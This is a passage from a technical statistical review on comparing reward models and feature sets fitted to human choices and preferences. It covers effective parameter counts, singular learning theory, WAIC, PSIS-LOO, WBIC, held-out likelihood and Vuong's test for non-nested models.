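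$$\text{df} = \frac{1}{\sigma^2} \sum_{i=1}^n \text{Cov}(\hat y_i, y_i)$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance. The expected squared error on new data exceeds the error on the original data by $2\sigma^2$ times this number, so it has the same role as $k$ in AIC. *On the "degrees of freedom" of the lasso* (2007) proved that the number of non-zero weights is an unbiased estimate of it. The result assumes normal noise, fixed features and a value of $\lambda$ chosen in advance. If some of the selected features are redundant, the right count is the rank of the selected set, according to *Degrees of freedom in lasso problems* (2011).

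This is surprising, because the lasso uses the data to decide which features to keep, and that search should add extra degrees of freedom. Tibshirani (2014), in *Degrees of Freedom and Model Search*, explains that it does, but shrinking the selected weights removes degrees of freedom and, on average, exactly cancels the increase.

Best-subset selection searches for features much as the lasso does, but it does not shrink their weights. Tibshirani compared the two methods on 100 simulated datasets, each with 20 observations and ten correlated features. When best-subset selection kept slightly fewer than three features on average, it used about nine degrees of freedom. Refitting the lasso's chosen features without a penalty also removes the shrinkage that compensates for the search, so the number of non-zero weights is lower than the refitted model's degrees of freedom.

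For softmax rewards, the result holds only approximately. *AIC for Non-concave Penalized Likelihood Method* (2015) extends the result to generalised linear models in large samples, for a family of penalties that rise more steeply near zero than L1. *On the Consistency of the Bias Correction Term of the AIC* (2016) also covers L1-type penalties. It shows that the number of non-zero weights is the right correction if the penalty changes with the sample size at certain rates, but that another rate requires an extra term that the researcher must estimate by simulation.

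One-off softmax choices belong to this class of models, and so do whole routes when moves are deterministic and rewards are undiscounted. In other tasks the action values are not linear in the weights, so less theory is available. The simple count also fails for some other penalties, including the elastic net, which adds a penalty on squared weights. That penalty shrinks the selected weights further, so each counts as less than one parameter.

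### Priors and pooled weights

Gelman and colleagues count a parameter as 1 if all the information about it comes from the data, 0 if all of it comes from the prior, and something in between otherwise. The count can depend on the data as well as the model. For example, if a researcher requires the weight on travel time to be negative, it counts as about half a parameter when the data place it near zero and a full parameter when they place it far below zero.

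Hierarchical models include this kind of shrinkage by design. In the earlier example, 20 people's weights on tolls vary around a shared average with standard deviation 0.5, and each step carries information of 0.1. With 300 steps per person, each personal weight counts as 30/(30 + 4), or 0.88, of a parameter. Including the shared average, the model has 17.8 effective parameters. With only ten steps per person, the total is 4.8 because the estimates stay much closer to the average. AIC has no natural way to count these weights because it assumes maximum likelihood estimates.

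### Reading the counts from WAIC and PSIS-LOO

For both Bayesian criteria, the effective number of parameters is lpd minus the estimate of elpd. These counts, written $p_{\text{waic}}$ and $p_{\text{loo}}$, need no correction for redundant weights. Posterior draws can differ greatly along a flat direction, but they give the same predictions, so the direction adds nothing to either count.

A low parameter count therefore does not show that the data have determined the weights. In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) found that many combinations of true quality and of satisfied and dissatisfied users' response rates fit sparse ratings of AI chatbots equally well. With weak priors, their estimates of average quality were wrong by 22 to 33 percentage points. Adding prior information about response rates reduced the error to between 4 and 13 points.

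The counts also depend on the method. For the test-preparation experiments in eight schools, Gelman and colleagues fitted a hierarchical model whose effective number of parameters was 1.3 by WAIC, 1.8 by leave-one-out and 2.8 by DIC. A model with a separate, unpooled effect for each school had a WAIC count of 4.0, half its eight parameters. Vehtari and colleagues found the same halving when they made the school effects so large that the hierarchical model hardly pooled them. Exact leave-one-out can then give a count above eight, because data from the other schools barely help predict the one left out. Vehtari and colleagues warn against reading too much into $p_{\text{waic}}$, whose purpose is to correct the score.

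In well-behaved models, $p_{\text{loo}}$ is below both the number of parameters and the number of observations. Stan's glossary suggests ways to interpret $p_{\text{loo}}$ when some Pareto k values exceed 0.7.

| $p_{\text{loo}}$ | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Far below the number of parameters | The model is misspecified |
| Below it, with more than one parameter per five observations | The model is very flexible or its prior is weak, so prediction is hard even if the model is correct |
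| Above it | The model is badly misspecified |

The last row is easiest to explain in a large sample, where $p_{\text{waic}}$ approaches the trace in Takeuchi's criterion, TIC. This trace exceeds the number of weights when choices vary more than the model predicts. In the town whose commuters split between the fastest and slowest roads, for example, the trace was 1.5 for a single weight.

The choice of observation unit can make the discrepancy much larger. In the example where ten people always take A and ten always take B, the shared-probability model has one parameter. WAIC and exact leave-one-out both give it an effective count of 1.0 if each choice is an observation, but 10.0 if each person is. The high count is a sign that people differ, which the model does not allow. This misfit does not show up in the count when individual choices are the units.

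High counts can also occur without any Pareto k warnings. *P_loo >> p but no pareto-k warnings*, a discussion on Stan's user forum, reports a count of 214 for a model with 109 parameters and 7,796 observations, for which DIC gave 109. A developer of the software had seen similar results when a model assumed no variation between people but the data showed some, and noted that the problem seemed to disappear with data simulated from the model. The discussion did not settle the cause. For a reward model, a sensible first check would be whether the fitted model reproduces the differences between people or trips.

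### Features tried and dropped

None of these counts includes features that the researcher tested and discarded. Suppose a researcher tests 20 useless, uncorrelated features and keeps each one that lowers AIC. About three will pass, as calculated earlier. Tibshirani's formula for the degrees of freedom of such a search is exact for normal data and should be close for softmax choices in a large sample. It gives the following results.

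| Rule | Features kept, on average | Degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a feature if it lowers AIC | 3.1 | 11.4 |
| Keep a feature if it lowers BIC, with 200 choices | 0.4 | 3.0 |
| Lasso with the same cutoff as AIC | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Keep all 20 | 20 | 20 |

The final AIC includes an average penalty of 6.3 for the selected features, but a fair penalty for the whole search would be 22.9. The selected features happened to fit this record well, so their gains are larger than those of a typical useless feature.

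Automatic screening has the same effect. Baimukashev and colleagues ranked their candidate features with F-statistics computed from the demonstrations, then learned weights for the best ones. An AIC that counted only the surviving features would ignore the screening step. The penalty can also be too large, for example if a reward table has redundant entries. A raw count like the one Gupta and colleagues used for a Tower of Hanoi reward with 81 state weights therefore needs checking for both errors.

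Tuning constants can also add to the hidden count. If a researcher tries several discount factors and keeps the one with the highest likelihood, the discount factor is a fitted parameter and should add up to one to the count. The lasso result requires a fixed $\lambda$, so it no longer applies exactly if the researcher picks $\lambda$ using the same data. PSIS-LOO does not correct for any of this, because it reweights draws from a model the researcher has already chosen with all the data. With $K$-fold cross-validation, the researcher can repeat the entire procedure, including screening and tuning, on each training set, so that the held-out choices do not influence which features the model contains.

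## Complexity measures for neural reward models

A neural reward model takes the same kinds of input as a weighted sum, such as travel time and road surface, but learns how to combine them. Its inputs still form a feature set, so a researcher may want to know whether adding an input improves predictions. The researcher can't use AIC or BIC to test this for a network, because both penalize the number of parameters, which is a poor guide to how freely a network fits the data.

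### 360 million parameters and 110 million trips

In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes and colleagues (2023) fitted a reward with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips. The model's loss on held-out trips (minus the log probability of the route the driver took) averaged 8.2. For this many parameters, AIC would subtract 3.3 per trip from the log-likelihood, and BIC would subtract 30, nearly four times the average loss.

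Nearly all of the parameters are separate weights for each link in the road graph, and the neural network has only 144,000 weights. The table gives held-out results for drivers in nine metropolitan areas, but its parameter counts are for the worldwide models.

| Reward | Parameters | Loss per trip | Routes matched exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 3,900 | 3.93 | 45.5% |
| Network | 144,000 | 3.59 | 46.3% |
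| Link weights | 360 million | 26.75 | 49.3% |
| Network and link weights | 360 million | 2.88 | 50.3% |

AIC assumes that every parameter is at its maximum likelihood value. Barnes and colleagues start the link weights at zero, shrink them with an L1 penalty, and stop training after a set number of steps. The weight of a link that few drivers use probably stays close to zero, so it adds much less than one effective parameter.

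Neural networks would be a problem for AIC and BIC even without penalties or early stopping, because many different weights give the same predictions. Swapping two hidden units, along with their connections, leaves the predictions unchanged. So does doubling a unit's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights, if the network uses rectified linear units, which pass on positive inputs and turn negative ones into zero. Such models are singular, and Murfet, Wei and colleagues (2020) point out in *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* that their Fisher information matrix lacks full rank at all nontrivial weights. The likelihood then lacks the bell-shaped peak that the derivations of AIC and BIC both need.

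### The learning coefficient

Sumio Watanabe's theory of singular models starts from the share of prior probability on weights that predict almost as well as the best ones. Let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the share whose expected log probability per choice is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. In a regular model with $k$ weights, it shrinks like $\varepsilon^{k/2}$. In a singular model it shrinks like

$$V(\varepsilon) \propto \varepsilon^{\lambda} \left(\log \tfrac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)^{m-1}$$

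where $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient and $m$ is a whole number called its multiplicity. With $n$ observations, the data can't separate weights that differ by much less than $1/n$ in expected log probability. The marginal likelihood therefore depends on $V(1/n)$, and Watanabe gives the expansion

$$-\log p(y \mid M) \approx -\ell(\theta_0) + \lambda \log n - (m-1)\log\log n$$

where $\theta_0$ is any best set of weights. For a regular model, $\lambda = k/2$ and $m = 1$, which gives half of BIC. For a singular model that contains the true choice probabilities, Murfet and colleagues note that $\lambda$ is at most $k/2$ and can be much smaller. They treat $2\lambda$ as the effective number of parameters, although it need not be a whole number. Watanabe works through a small network with three weights and finds $\lambda = 3/4$, so the network counts as one and a half parameters.

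The learning coefficient $\lambda$ also approximates how far the elpd of a posterior average falls short of the best possible, as $k/2$ does in a regular model. Murfet and colleagues say that in singular models the shortfall is generally larger for a single best-fitting set of weights. Averaging over the posterior therefore improves prediction more for a network than for a weighted sum, where the two shortfalls agree in large samples.

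### A reward with weight a times b

The simplest singular reward has one feature whose weight is a product, $a \times b$. It is a network with one input, one hidden unit and no nonlinearity. Suppose a person chooses between two options that differ by one unit of the feature, so their rewards differ by $ab$. If the person has no preference, every pair $(a, b)$ with $a = 0$ or $b = 0$ is correct. These pairs form a cross, and the model is singular at the centre, where $a = b = 0$.

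Near the cross, the expected loss per choice is about $a^2b^2/8$. For a loss of this form, Watanabe's formula gives $\lambda = 1/2$ and $m = 2$. BIC would use $k/2 = 1$ in place of $\lambda$.

We can compare this model with one that has a single weight $d$ for the reward difference. Suppose each weight has a uniform prior from −1 to 1 and exactly half of the choices are A. Both models then fit as well as a model with no preference, and their log marginal likelihoods are lower than its log marginal likelihood only because of their extra flexibility. The table shows the exact drop in log marginal likelihood next to half the BIC penalty.

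| Choices | One weight: half BIC | One weight: exact | Product: half BIC | Product: exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2.65 | 1.73 | 5.30 | 0.78 |
| 20,000 | 4.95 | 4.03 | 9.90 | 2.44 |
| 2,000,000 | 7.25 | 6.34 | 14.51 | 4.36 |

BIC penalizes the product twice as much as the single weight, but the product's actual penalty is smaller than the single weight's. This is because multiplying two uniform weights concentrates the prior near zero, where the true value lies. BIC's error is a constant 0.92 for the single weight, but for the product it grows from 4.5 to 10.1 as the number of choices increases.

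If the person does have a preference, the correct pairs lie on a smooth curve instead of a cross. The coefficient is still 1/2, but $m$ falls to 1, which removes the log log $n$ discount. The right penalty for a singular model depends on the unknown truth, so a researcher cannot determine it from the network's architecture.

### WBIC and WAIC

Watanabe's widely applicable Bayesian information criterion, or WBIC, avoids the need to know $\lambda$. It uses a tempered posterior, in which the likelihood is raised to a power $\beta$ below one:

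$$p_\beta(\theta \mid y) \propto p(\theta)\exp(\beta\,\ell(\theta)), \qquad \beta = \frac{1}{\log n}$$

WBIC is the average of $-\ell(\theta)$ over this distribution. It has the same $\lambda \log n$ term as the negative log marginal likelihood, and one MCMC run is enough to compute it. For the 200 choices, WBIC gives a complexity penalty of about 2.6 for the single weight and 1.1 for the product. Both figures are somewhat too high, but their order is correct.

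The tempered run cannot supply ordinary WAIC directly, because WAIC requires draws at $\beta = 1$. WAIC remains valid for singular models because it estimates its correction from the variance of the log-likelihoods, without assuming a bell-shaped posterior. In a singular model, its effective number of parameters need not equal $2\lambda$, because it measures how much the recorded choices overstate the model's predictive accuracy, whereas $2\lambda$ measures how quickly the marginal likelihood falls with more data.

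The theory assumes independent observations from one distribution. Separate trips by similar drivers may come close to this, but the steps within a trip do not. As with BIC, it is unclear which unit $n$ should count in WBIC. The choice changes the inverse temperature $\beta$, which would be 0.33 for 20 people, 0.19 for 200 trajectories or 0.11 for 6,000 steps.

Watanabe's theory also requires a condition on how much the log-likelihood ratio varies. The condition holds if the model contains the true choice probabilities or is regular, but it can fail otherwise, so the theory may not cover a neural reward fitted to people who don't choose by softmax. For undiscounted route models with linear rewards, Barnes and colleagues prove that the loss becomes infinite when rewards are too close to zero, because the number of long routes grows faster than their individual probabilities shrink. A sampler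 has to avoid that region.

### Estimating the coefficient for a trained network

Researchers usually estimate a local learning coefficient, which describes the weights around one trained solution $\theta^*$. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) gives the formula it uses for transformers, the networks behind language models. In the notation used here, it is

$$\hat\lambda(\theta^*) = \beta\left[\ell(\theta^*) - \mathbb{E}_\beta\,\ell(\theta)\right]$$

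The average is over a tempered posterior with an extra term that penalises distance from $\theta^*$. Researchers typically sample this posterior with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which adds random noise to ordinary training steps. If the log-likelihood falls only slightly as the sampled weights move away from $\theta^*$, $\hat\lambda$ is low.

The estimate depends heavily on the sampler's settings. According to *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026), a larger $n\beta$ keeps the sampler close to the solution and reduces the bias, but makes the estimate noisier. If $n\beta$ is too small, the sampler can cross into the neighbourhood of a different solution. The bias shrinks only in proportion to $1/\log(n\beta)$. In the product example, where the true coefficient is 0.5, even a perfect sampler with $\beta = 1/\log n$ would estimate 0.22 from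 200 choices, 0.37 from 20,000 and 0.41 from 2 million. Multiplying such an estimate by log $n$ gives the same penalty as WBIC, about 1.1 for 200 choices. This is above the exact value of 0.78, but much closer to it than the 2.65 that the true coefficient would give, because the low estimate partly reflects the log log $n$ discount.

Exact values of the local learning coefficient would help to calibrate the samplers. Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara (2026), in *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models*, present the first algorithm that always finds this coefficient for a two-parameter model whose divergence from the truth behaves like a polynomial. The product reward is one such model. They also find that adding layers to polynomial networks that reuse their weights can lower the coefficient. They stress that Langevin estimates come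 with no guarantee that the sampler has converged, and they describe the extension to dependent data as an open research direction.

For larger networks, theory mostly provides bounds. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) derives one for networks with smooth (real-analytic) activation functions, and notes that an earlier bound was sometimes far above the known value. A penalty based on an upper bound errs towards the smaller model. If the bound is loose, the penalty on larger models is too heavy, as with BIC, though less so.

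Hayashi, Kutsuna and Takamuku (2025), in *An Asymptotic Equation Linking WAIC and WBIC in Singular Models*, show how to approximate both criteria from the tempered draws alone. They estimate $\lambda$ as $\beta^2$ times the variance of the total log-likelihood across draws. On the scale of minus elpd, their approximation is

$$\text{WAIC} \approx \text{WBIC} - \hat\lambda(\log n - 1) + \frac{1}{2\log n}\sum_{i=1}^n \text{Var}_\beta\left[\log p(y_i \mid \theta)\right]$$

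This would save one of two sampling runs, which matters when every draw requires planning. But the error in the total is of order $\sqrt{\log n}$, which is 2.3 for 200 observations and 3.0 for 10,000, up to an unknown constant. The error per choice vanishes as $n$ grows, but a few units of total elpd can decide a comparison of feature sets, so the error could reverse the ranking. Hayashi and colleagues also assume independent data and offer the equation as a theoretical foundation, so a second run at $\beta = 1$ is safer.

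### Laplace approximations and Hessian measures

A Laplace approximation needs only a trained network and its Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. It takes much less computation than sampling, but it assumes a bell-shaped posterior peak, which singular models lack.

The Laplace approximation can fail badly for the product reward. With standard normal priors on $a$ and $b$ and 200 evenly split choices, the posterior peaks at $a = b = 0$. Every second derivative of the log-likelihood is zero there, so the approximation returns the prior. It gives the reward difference a standard deviation of 1, compared with about 0.11 under the true posterior. It also puts the complexity penalty in the log marginal likelihood at zero, when the correct figure is 1.18.

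Hessian-based effective dimension has a related flaw. Maddox and colleagues compute it by summing $h/(h + 1/\tau^2)$ over the Hessian's eigenvalues $h$, where $\tau$ is the prior standard deviation. For a weighted sum of features, this is the ratio used earlier to count the toll-bridge weight as a fraction of a parameter. In the product example with $\tau = 1$, the measure is 0 at $a = b = 0$ and 0.98 at $a = 1$, $b = 0$. Predictions are identical at both points, so the count depends on where training stops. Murfet and colleagues reject such measures for neural networks for this reason.

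They also tested Laplace approximations on small simulated regression problems, using at most the last two layers (18 weights). The approximations' errors were at least ten times those of the other methods.

Size is the other obstacle. The Hessian of the 144,000-weight Google Maps network would have about 21 billion entries, so users of large networks apply the approximation to a small subset of the weights. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024) does this for a reward model of chatbot answers. Such models learn from pairwise preferences, in which a person picks the better of two answers. The Bradley-Terry model then gives the first answer a probability of

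$$p(y \succ y') = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(r(y') - r(y))}$$

which is a softmax over two options with no later consequences, so nobody has to solve a planning problem.

The subset in that paper is the low-rank adaptation (LoRA) weights. LoRA fine-tunes a language model by adding the product of two small matrices to each of its large ones. This is a matrix version of $a \times b$, and it is singular for the same reason. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) credits the method with better-calibrated probabilities in fine-tuned language models. Better calibration is a good reason to use the method for predictions, but it does not show that the resulting marginal likelihood ranks models correctly.

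### Bayesian last layers and ensembles

A researcher can restore a regular model by freezing everything except the final linear layer, which then computes a weighted sum of fixed features. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) applies a Laplace approximation to a final layer of about 512 parameters on top of a frozen language model, so the Hessian has only 262,144 entries. The paper uses the resulting uncertainty to decide which pairs of answers to show people next, not to compare feature sets.

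AIC or WAIC for the last layer would count only its 512 weights. This is fair if the frozen part was trained on other data. If the frozen part was also trained on the same preferences, the score leaves out that fitting, just as an AIC computed after automatic screening leaves out the discarded features. The remedy in both cases is to hold out some preferences before any training begins.

Ensembles need no Hessian or prior. The researcher trains several networks from different random starting points and averages their predicted probabilities. To save computation, the members can share one language model and differ only in a small network at the end. *RewardUQ* (2026) uses this design as one of its methods for measuring uncertainty in preference models.

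An ensemble predicts held-out choices well but is a poor substitute for posterior draws in WAIC or PSIS-LOO. Its members differ because of their random starts and the details of training, and these differences need not match the posterior variance that WAIC's penalty requires. An ensemble also has too few members for importance sampling. With ten draws, the loo package's threshold for Pareto k is zero, so any heavy-tailed set of weights would fail.

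### WAIC and PSIS-LOO on Bayesian networks

Both criteria are easy to compute with draws from the whole network's posterior. Sheinkman and Wade (2025), in *The Architecture and Evaluation of Bayesian Neural Networks*, tried this on simulated regression data. They trained networks on 370 noisy points from the middle of a wavy curve's range and tested them on 130 points outside that region. They varied the width from 20 to 2,000 hidden units and used two activation functions. They approximated the posterior with either Hamiltonian Monte Carlo or mean-field variational inference, which fits a separate normal distribution to each weight.

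Networks with a higher PSIS-LOO score tended to have lower prediction errors on the new points, and WAIC showed nearly the same pattern. For some networks, high Pareto k values indicated that the PSIS-LOO estimate might be unreliable. Sheinkman and Wade took the agreement with WAIC as a sign that the estimates were relatively reliable, but this agreement is weak evidence because both criteria use the same draws and influential observations distort both. Refitting without the high-k points would be a better check.

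The experiment was also an unusual test, because leave-one-out estimates how well a model predicts data like its training data, not data from a new region. The scores still ranked the networks sensibly, which is encouraging, but this result comes from a single artificial curve.

The two inference methods produced scores on different scales, with variational fits generally scoring lower, especially for wide networks. A researcher who fitted one feature set by sampling and another by variational inference could therefore mistake a difference between algorithms for a difference between features. In wide networks with sigmoid activations, the variational posterior also reverted to the prior regardless of the data, so every input would appear irrelevant in a comparison.

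Sampling can understate WAIC's penalty, because a network's posterior has many separate peaks and a sampler that explores only one of them will understate the variance. In the out-of-range test, the Monte Carlo intervals for the widest networks covered almost none of the true curve. Sampling is also slow. One run for a network with 20 hidden units took as long as 35 variational fits, and going from one layer to six multiplied the sampling time by more than 15 or 30, depending on the activation function. These runs involved no planning, whereas a sampler for a reward network fitted to demonstrations would also have to solve the soft Bellman equations at every step.

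### Structural risk minimisation

Qu, He and colleagues (2023), in *Model Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Structural Risk Minimization*, choose a reward class without using a likelihood or a posterior. If an expert's policy is optimal for a reward, small changes to the policy cannot improve the expected total reward, so its gradient with respect to the policy's parameters is zero. Qu and colleagues estimate this gradient from $M$ demonstrated trajectories and use its average size as the measure of misfit, $\hat\epsilon(r)$. They then choose the class $\mathcal{F}_j$ and the reward $r$ within it that minimise

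$$\hat\epsilon(r) + 2R(\mathcal{F}_j)$$

The penalty $R$ comes from Rademacher complexity, which measures how closely the functions in a class can match random labels of +1 and −1. For a weighted sum of features, the bound on this complexity is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{M}}\sum_p \Phi_p$$

where $\Phi_p$ is the largest size of feature $p$ in the data. Every reward of zero has a zero gradient, so Qu and colleagues require the weights to be non-negative and sum to one.

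A test of the method used a simulated control problem with five nested reward classes. The first class contained linear terms in the state and action. The second added squared state terms, and the third added squared action terms, making it the smallest class that contained the true reward. The fourth and fifth added cubic terms. With 1,000 trajectories of 50 steps, the misfit fell until the third class and then stayed nearly flat, while the penalty kept rising. The method chose the third class in most of 50 trials and sometimes chose a class that was too small.

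The guarantee behind the method covers any bounded reward class and doesn't require a regular model, but this generality makes the penalty cautious. Per trajectory, the penalty shrinks like $1/\sqrt{M}$, so a hundred times more data makes it only ten times smaller, whereas AIC's penalty shrinks like $1/M$. The penalty also depends on the features' units. Recording travel time in seconds instead of minutes makes that feature's share of the bound 60 times larger.

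The researcher must know the form of the expert's policy, and the expert must be close to optimal. People who choose by softmax usually don't meet the second condition. Even under their true reward, the gradient is not zero, because they would earn more by choosing the best action more consistently. The penalty also fails for large networks because, as Murfet and colleagues note, such networks can easily fit random labels, which makes their Rademacher complexity very large. Qu and colleagues suggest kernel functions as a more flexible alternative to weighted sums, but their simulations use only polynomial features and no human data.

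### Why researchers use held-out likelihood

A limited search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that used WAIC, WBIC or a learning coefficient to choose between reward networks fitted to human demonstrations or pairwise preferences. Recent Bayesian work on preference models has other aims, such as choosing which comparisons to collect and discouraging chatbots from exploiting errors in the reward. *RewardUQ* compares models by how often they rank held-out pairs correctly and how well their confidence matches the results, and found that model size and initialisation had the most effect. Two networks with the same inputs and number of weights can therefore score differently because one started from better weights, and a parameter count does not measure that difference.

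Held-out likelihood needs only the probabilities a trained model assigns to new choices. It makes no assumption about the shape of the posterior, and it automatically accounts for early stopping, penalties and initialisation.

A single held-out split leaves less data for training, which matters little when data are plentiful. Barnes and colleagues had 10 million validation trips worldwide and 360,000 in their nine test areas. If the difference in log probability between two models had a standard deviation of 1 across trips, its average over 360,000 independent trips would have a standard error of 0.0017. Adding link weights to the network improved the average log probability by 0.71. With only a few hundred demonstrations, a single split would be too noisy, and the researcher would need $K$-fold cross-validation, retraining the network for each fold. Training on each feature set from several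 random starts would also help, since a difference between feature sets means little if it is smaller than the difference between starts.

If the validation choices also determine when to stop training or which network size to use, the final comparison needs a third set of data. How the data are split determines what the score measures. Barnes and colleagues divided two weeks of trips by date, so their results describe new trips on the same roads. Link weights learned in one city cannot predict routes in another.

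Likelihood can also disagree with other measures of success. In the Google Maps results, the link weights alone had by far the worst loss, 26.75, but matched more routes exactly than the network did. Log loss is very sensitive to confident mistakes. If one trip in ten had a probability of $e^{-250}$, those trips would add 25 to the average. Exact matching depends only on which route has the highest reward. Multiplying the whole reward by a positive constant doesn't change that route, but it can change the loss a great deal, so part of the gap in loss may come from the scale of the rewards. Fitting one scale factor per model on separate data would make the comparison of features fairer.

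The link weights also show how a reward can predict better for reasons unrelated to preferences. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because it had a gate, although the gate was never closed. The model learned a large positive reward for that stretch, which cancelled the penalty for private property and compensated for the error.

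## Comparing feature sets when neither contains the other

Two researchers may agree that drivers care about travel time but disagree about why some avoid the motorway. One adds tolls to the reward, and the other adds scenery. Neither reward is a special case of the other, so the feature sets are non-nested, and the usual test for extra features does not apply.

### Why the likelihood-ratio test fails

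The likelihood-ratio test compares twice the gain in log-likelihood with a chi-square distribution. It assumes that the smaller model is a special case of the larger one. If the extra features are useless, both models have the same best predictions, so the larger one gains only by fitting chance patterns, and that gain does not grow with the amount of data.

Even if tolls and scenery predict equally well on average, they usually give different predictions for individual trips. Chance then determines which does better on each trip, and the differences add up. If they have a standard deviation of 0.3 per trip, chance alone typically moves the total by about 4 over 200 trips and 30 over 10,000. *On the Estimation and Use of Statistical Modelling in Information Retrieval* (2019) notes that the chi-square distribution no longer holds when neither set contains the other. If both sets have two weights,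 the chi-square test would have zero degrees of freedom.

Differences in AIC, BIC, WAIC and PSIS-LOO still make sense because each criterion scores one model at a time, but they are noisier than in nested comparisons. In the commuter example, chance variation in the recorded data cancelled out of the difference because both models contained the true reward, but it generally doesn't cancel between non-nested sets.

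Both models must also predict the same recorded actions, with the same available alternatives and the same unit of observation. Suppose ten trips have no scenery rating and the software drops them from one model's fit without warning. If a typical trip has a log probability of −1, that model's log-likelihood rises by about 10 even though its predictions are no better.

### Taking the difference for each observation

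Let $d_i$ be the log probability of observation $i$ under feature set A minus its log probability under B, each predicted from the other observations. Sivula, Magnusson and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty in Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation Based Model Comparison*, give the total difference and its standard error as

$$\hat\Delta = \sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i, \qquad \text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{n}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(d_i-\bar d)^2}$$

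The standard error is $\sqrt n$ times the standard deviation of the differences. Suppose the differences across 40 trajectories average 0.15 in favour of A, with a standard deviation of 0.9.

| Summary of the 40 differences | Value |
|---|---|
| Total difference in elpd | 6.0 |
| Standard error | 5.7 |
| 95% interval | −5.2 to 17.2 |
| Probability that A predicts better (normal approximation) | 85% |
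| Akaike weight of A | 99.8% |

The Akaike weight comes from exponentiating the total difference, as in the target-tracking study, and here equals $e^{6}/(1+e^{6})$, or 99.8%. It ignores how much the differences vary between trajectories. If the difference were exactly 0.15 in A's favour on every trajectory, the evidence would be far stronger, but the weight would be the same. The paired comparison is inconclusive, and with the same mean and standard deviation, the researcher would need 144 trajectories for a difference of two standard errors.

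Pairing matters because some trajectories, such as long trips, are hard to predict under any reward and so have low probabilities in both models. If the log probabilities have a standard deviation of 10 across trajectories in each model, each model's total has a standard error of 63. Treating the totals as independent would give their difference a standard error of 89, instead of the paired value of 5.7. A researcher therefore can't judge a difference by checking whether the two models' separate error bars overlap.

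The formula treats the differences as independent, so the choice of step or person as the unit matters here too. Suppose there are 20 people with 300 steps each, and A leads by 0.01 per step, or 60 in total. The per-step differences have a standard deviation of 0.3 around each person's average, and those averages have a standard deviation of 0.03 between people. Treating the 6,000 steps as independent gives a standard error of 23, so the lead is 2.6 standard errors. Summing each person's differences first and treating the 20 totals as independent gives a standard error of 46, so the lead is only 1.3 standard errors.

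### Vuong's test

The economist Quang Vuong proposed a test for non-nested models in 1989. Its null hypothesis is that two models, each at its best possible weights, are equally far from the true choice probabilities in Kullback-Leibler divergence. The statistic is

$$z = \frac{\ell_A(\hat\theta_A) - \ell_B(\hat\theta_B)}{\sqrt n\,\hat\omega}$$

where $\hat\omega$ is the standard deviation, across observations, of the difference in log probability. In large samples $z$ follows a standard normal distribution under the null hypothesis, as long as the models make different predictions. A large positive value favours A, and a large negative value favours B. If the 40 differences above came from maximum likelihood fits, $z$ would be 1.05 and the two-sided p-value 0.29.

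When the models make identical predictions, $\omega$ is zero and the normal distribution no longer applies. This can happen even if neither model contains the other. *Model Selection of Nested and Non-Nested Item Response Models using Vuong Tests* (2018) calls models "overlapping" if they make identical predictions in some populations but not in others. A model with time and tolls overlaps with one with time and scenery, because both rewards reduce to time alone for drivers who ignore tolls and scenery. Even tolls alone and scenery alone overlap, since they predict the same behaviour when both weights are zero. Almost any two weighted sums of features therefore need a preliminary test of whether $\omega$ is zero.

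That test checks whether $\omega^2$ is zero by comparing $n\hat\omega^2$ with a weighted sum of chi-square variables. If it does not reject $\omega^2 = 0$, the researcher can't distinguish the two rewards from the data and stops there. Otherwise, the researcher goes on to $z$.

The larger feature set has an advantage in the numerator because it has more weights to fit. Vuong suggested subtracting a correction based on AIC or BIC. For models with $p$ and $q$ weights, these corrections are $p-q$ and $\tfrac12(p-q)\log n$, respectively. In the earlier example of 200 route choices, set A had three weights and a log-likelihood of −118, and set B had five weights and a log-likelihood of −115. Suppose the sets are non-nested and the difference in log-likelihood has a standard deviation of 0.3 per choice.

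| Correction | B's lead in log-likelihood | $z$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 0.71 |
| AIC | 1.0 | 0.24 |
| BIC | −2.3 | −0.54 |

B scores better on AIC and A scores better on BIC, but neither difference is distinguishable from chance. The BIC difference is 4.6 in A's favour, and the same standard deviation gives it a standard error of 8.5. In simulations, *Testing non-nested structural equation models* (2014) found that intervals calculated this way were slightly narrower than bootstrap intervals and about as good. They need only the two fitted models, whereas a bootstrap requires refitting both rewards to many resampled datasets.

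The test's preliminary step can make the false-positive rate of the whole procedure differ from its nominal level, according to *Model Selection for Ordinary Differential Equations* (2023). That paper instead uses a one-step test by Schennach and Wilhelm, which weights alternate observations slightly differently in the two likelihoods so that the variance in the test statistic's denominator does not vanish.

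*Model Selection in Panel Data Models* (Hahn, Liao and colleagues, 2026) shows that the classical test is invalid when models have separate parameters for each person, as they do with personal reward weights. Fitting these parameters inflates the maximised log-likelihood. The inflation grows with the number of people, and in a correct model it is about half a unit per personal weight. If one reward gives each of 20 people three personal weights and its rival gives each of them one, the inflation adds about 20 more units to the first reward's log-likelihood than to its rival's. Hahn and colleagues estimate this bias, subtract it, and adjust the standard error. Their version of the test can compare models that group people differently, such as one with a weight for each driver and another with a weight for each neighbourhood.

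The correction is half of AIC's because Vuong's null hypothesis concerns the best possible weights, while elpd concerns the fitted ones. With the AIC correction, the numerator of Vuong's statistic estimates the difference in elpd, so the test is closely related to the paired leave-one-out comparison.

Neither method can detect that both rewards are bad. *J- and MJ-Type Tests for Non-Nested Parametric Survival Models* (2026) points out that a $z$ near zero is compatible with two good models or two equally poor ones. It proposes testing each candidate separately against the hypothesis that it generated the data, so that every candidate can be rejected. This is a strict standard for human choices, since no softmax reward is likely to be exactly true and enough data would reject them all.

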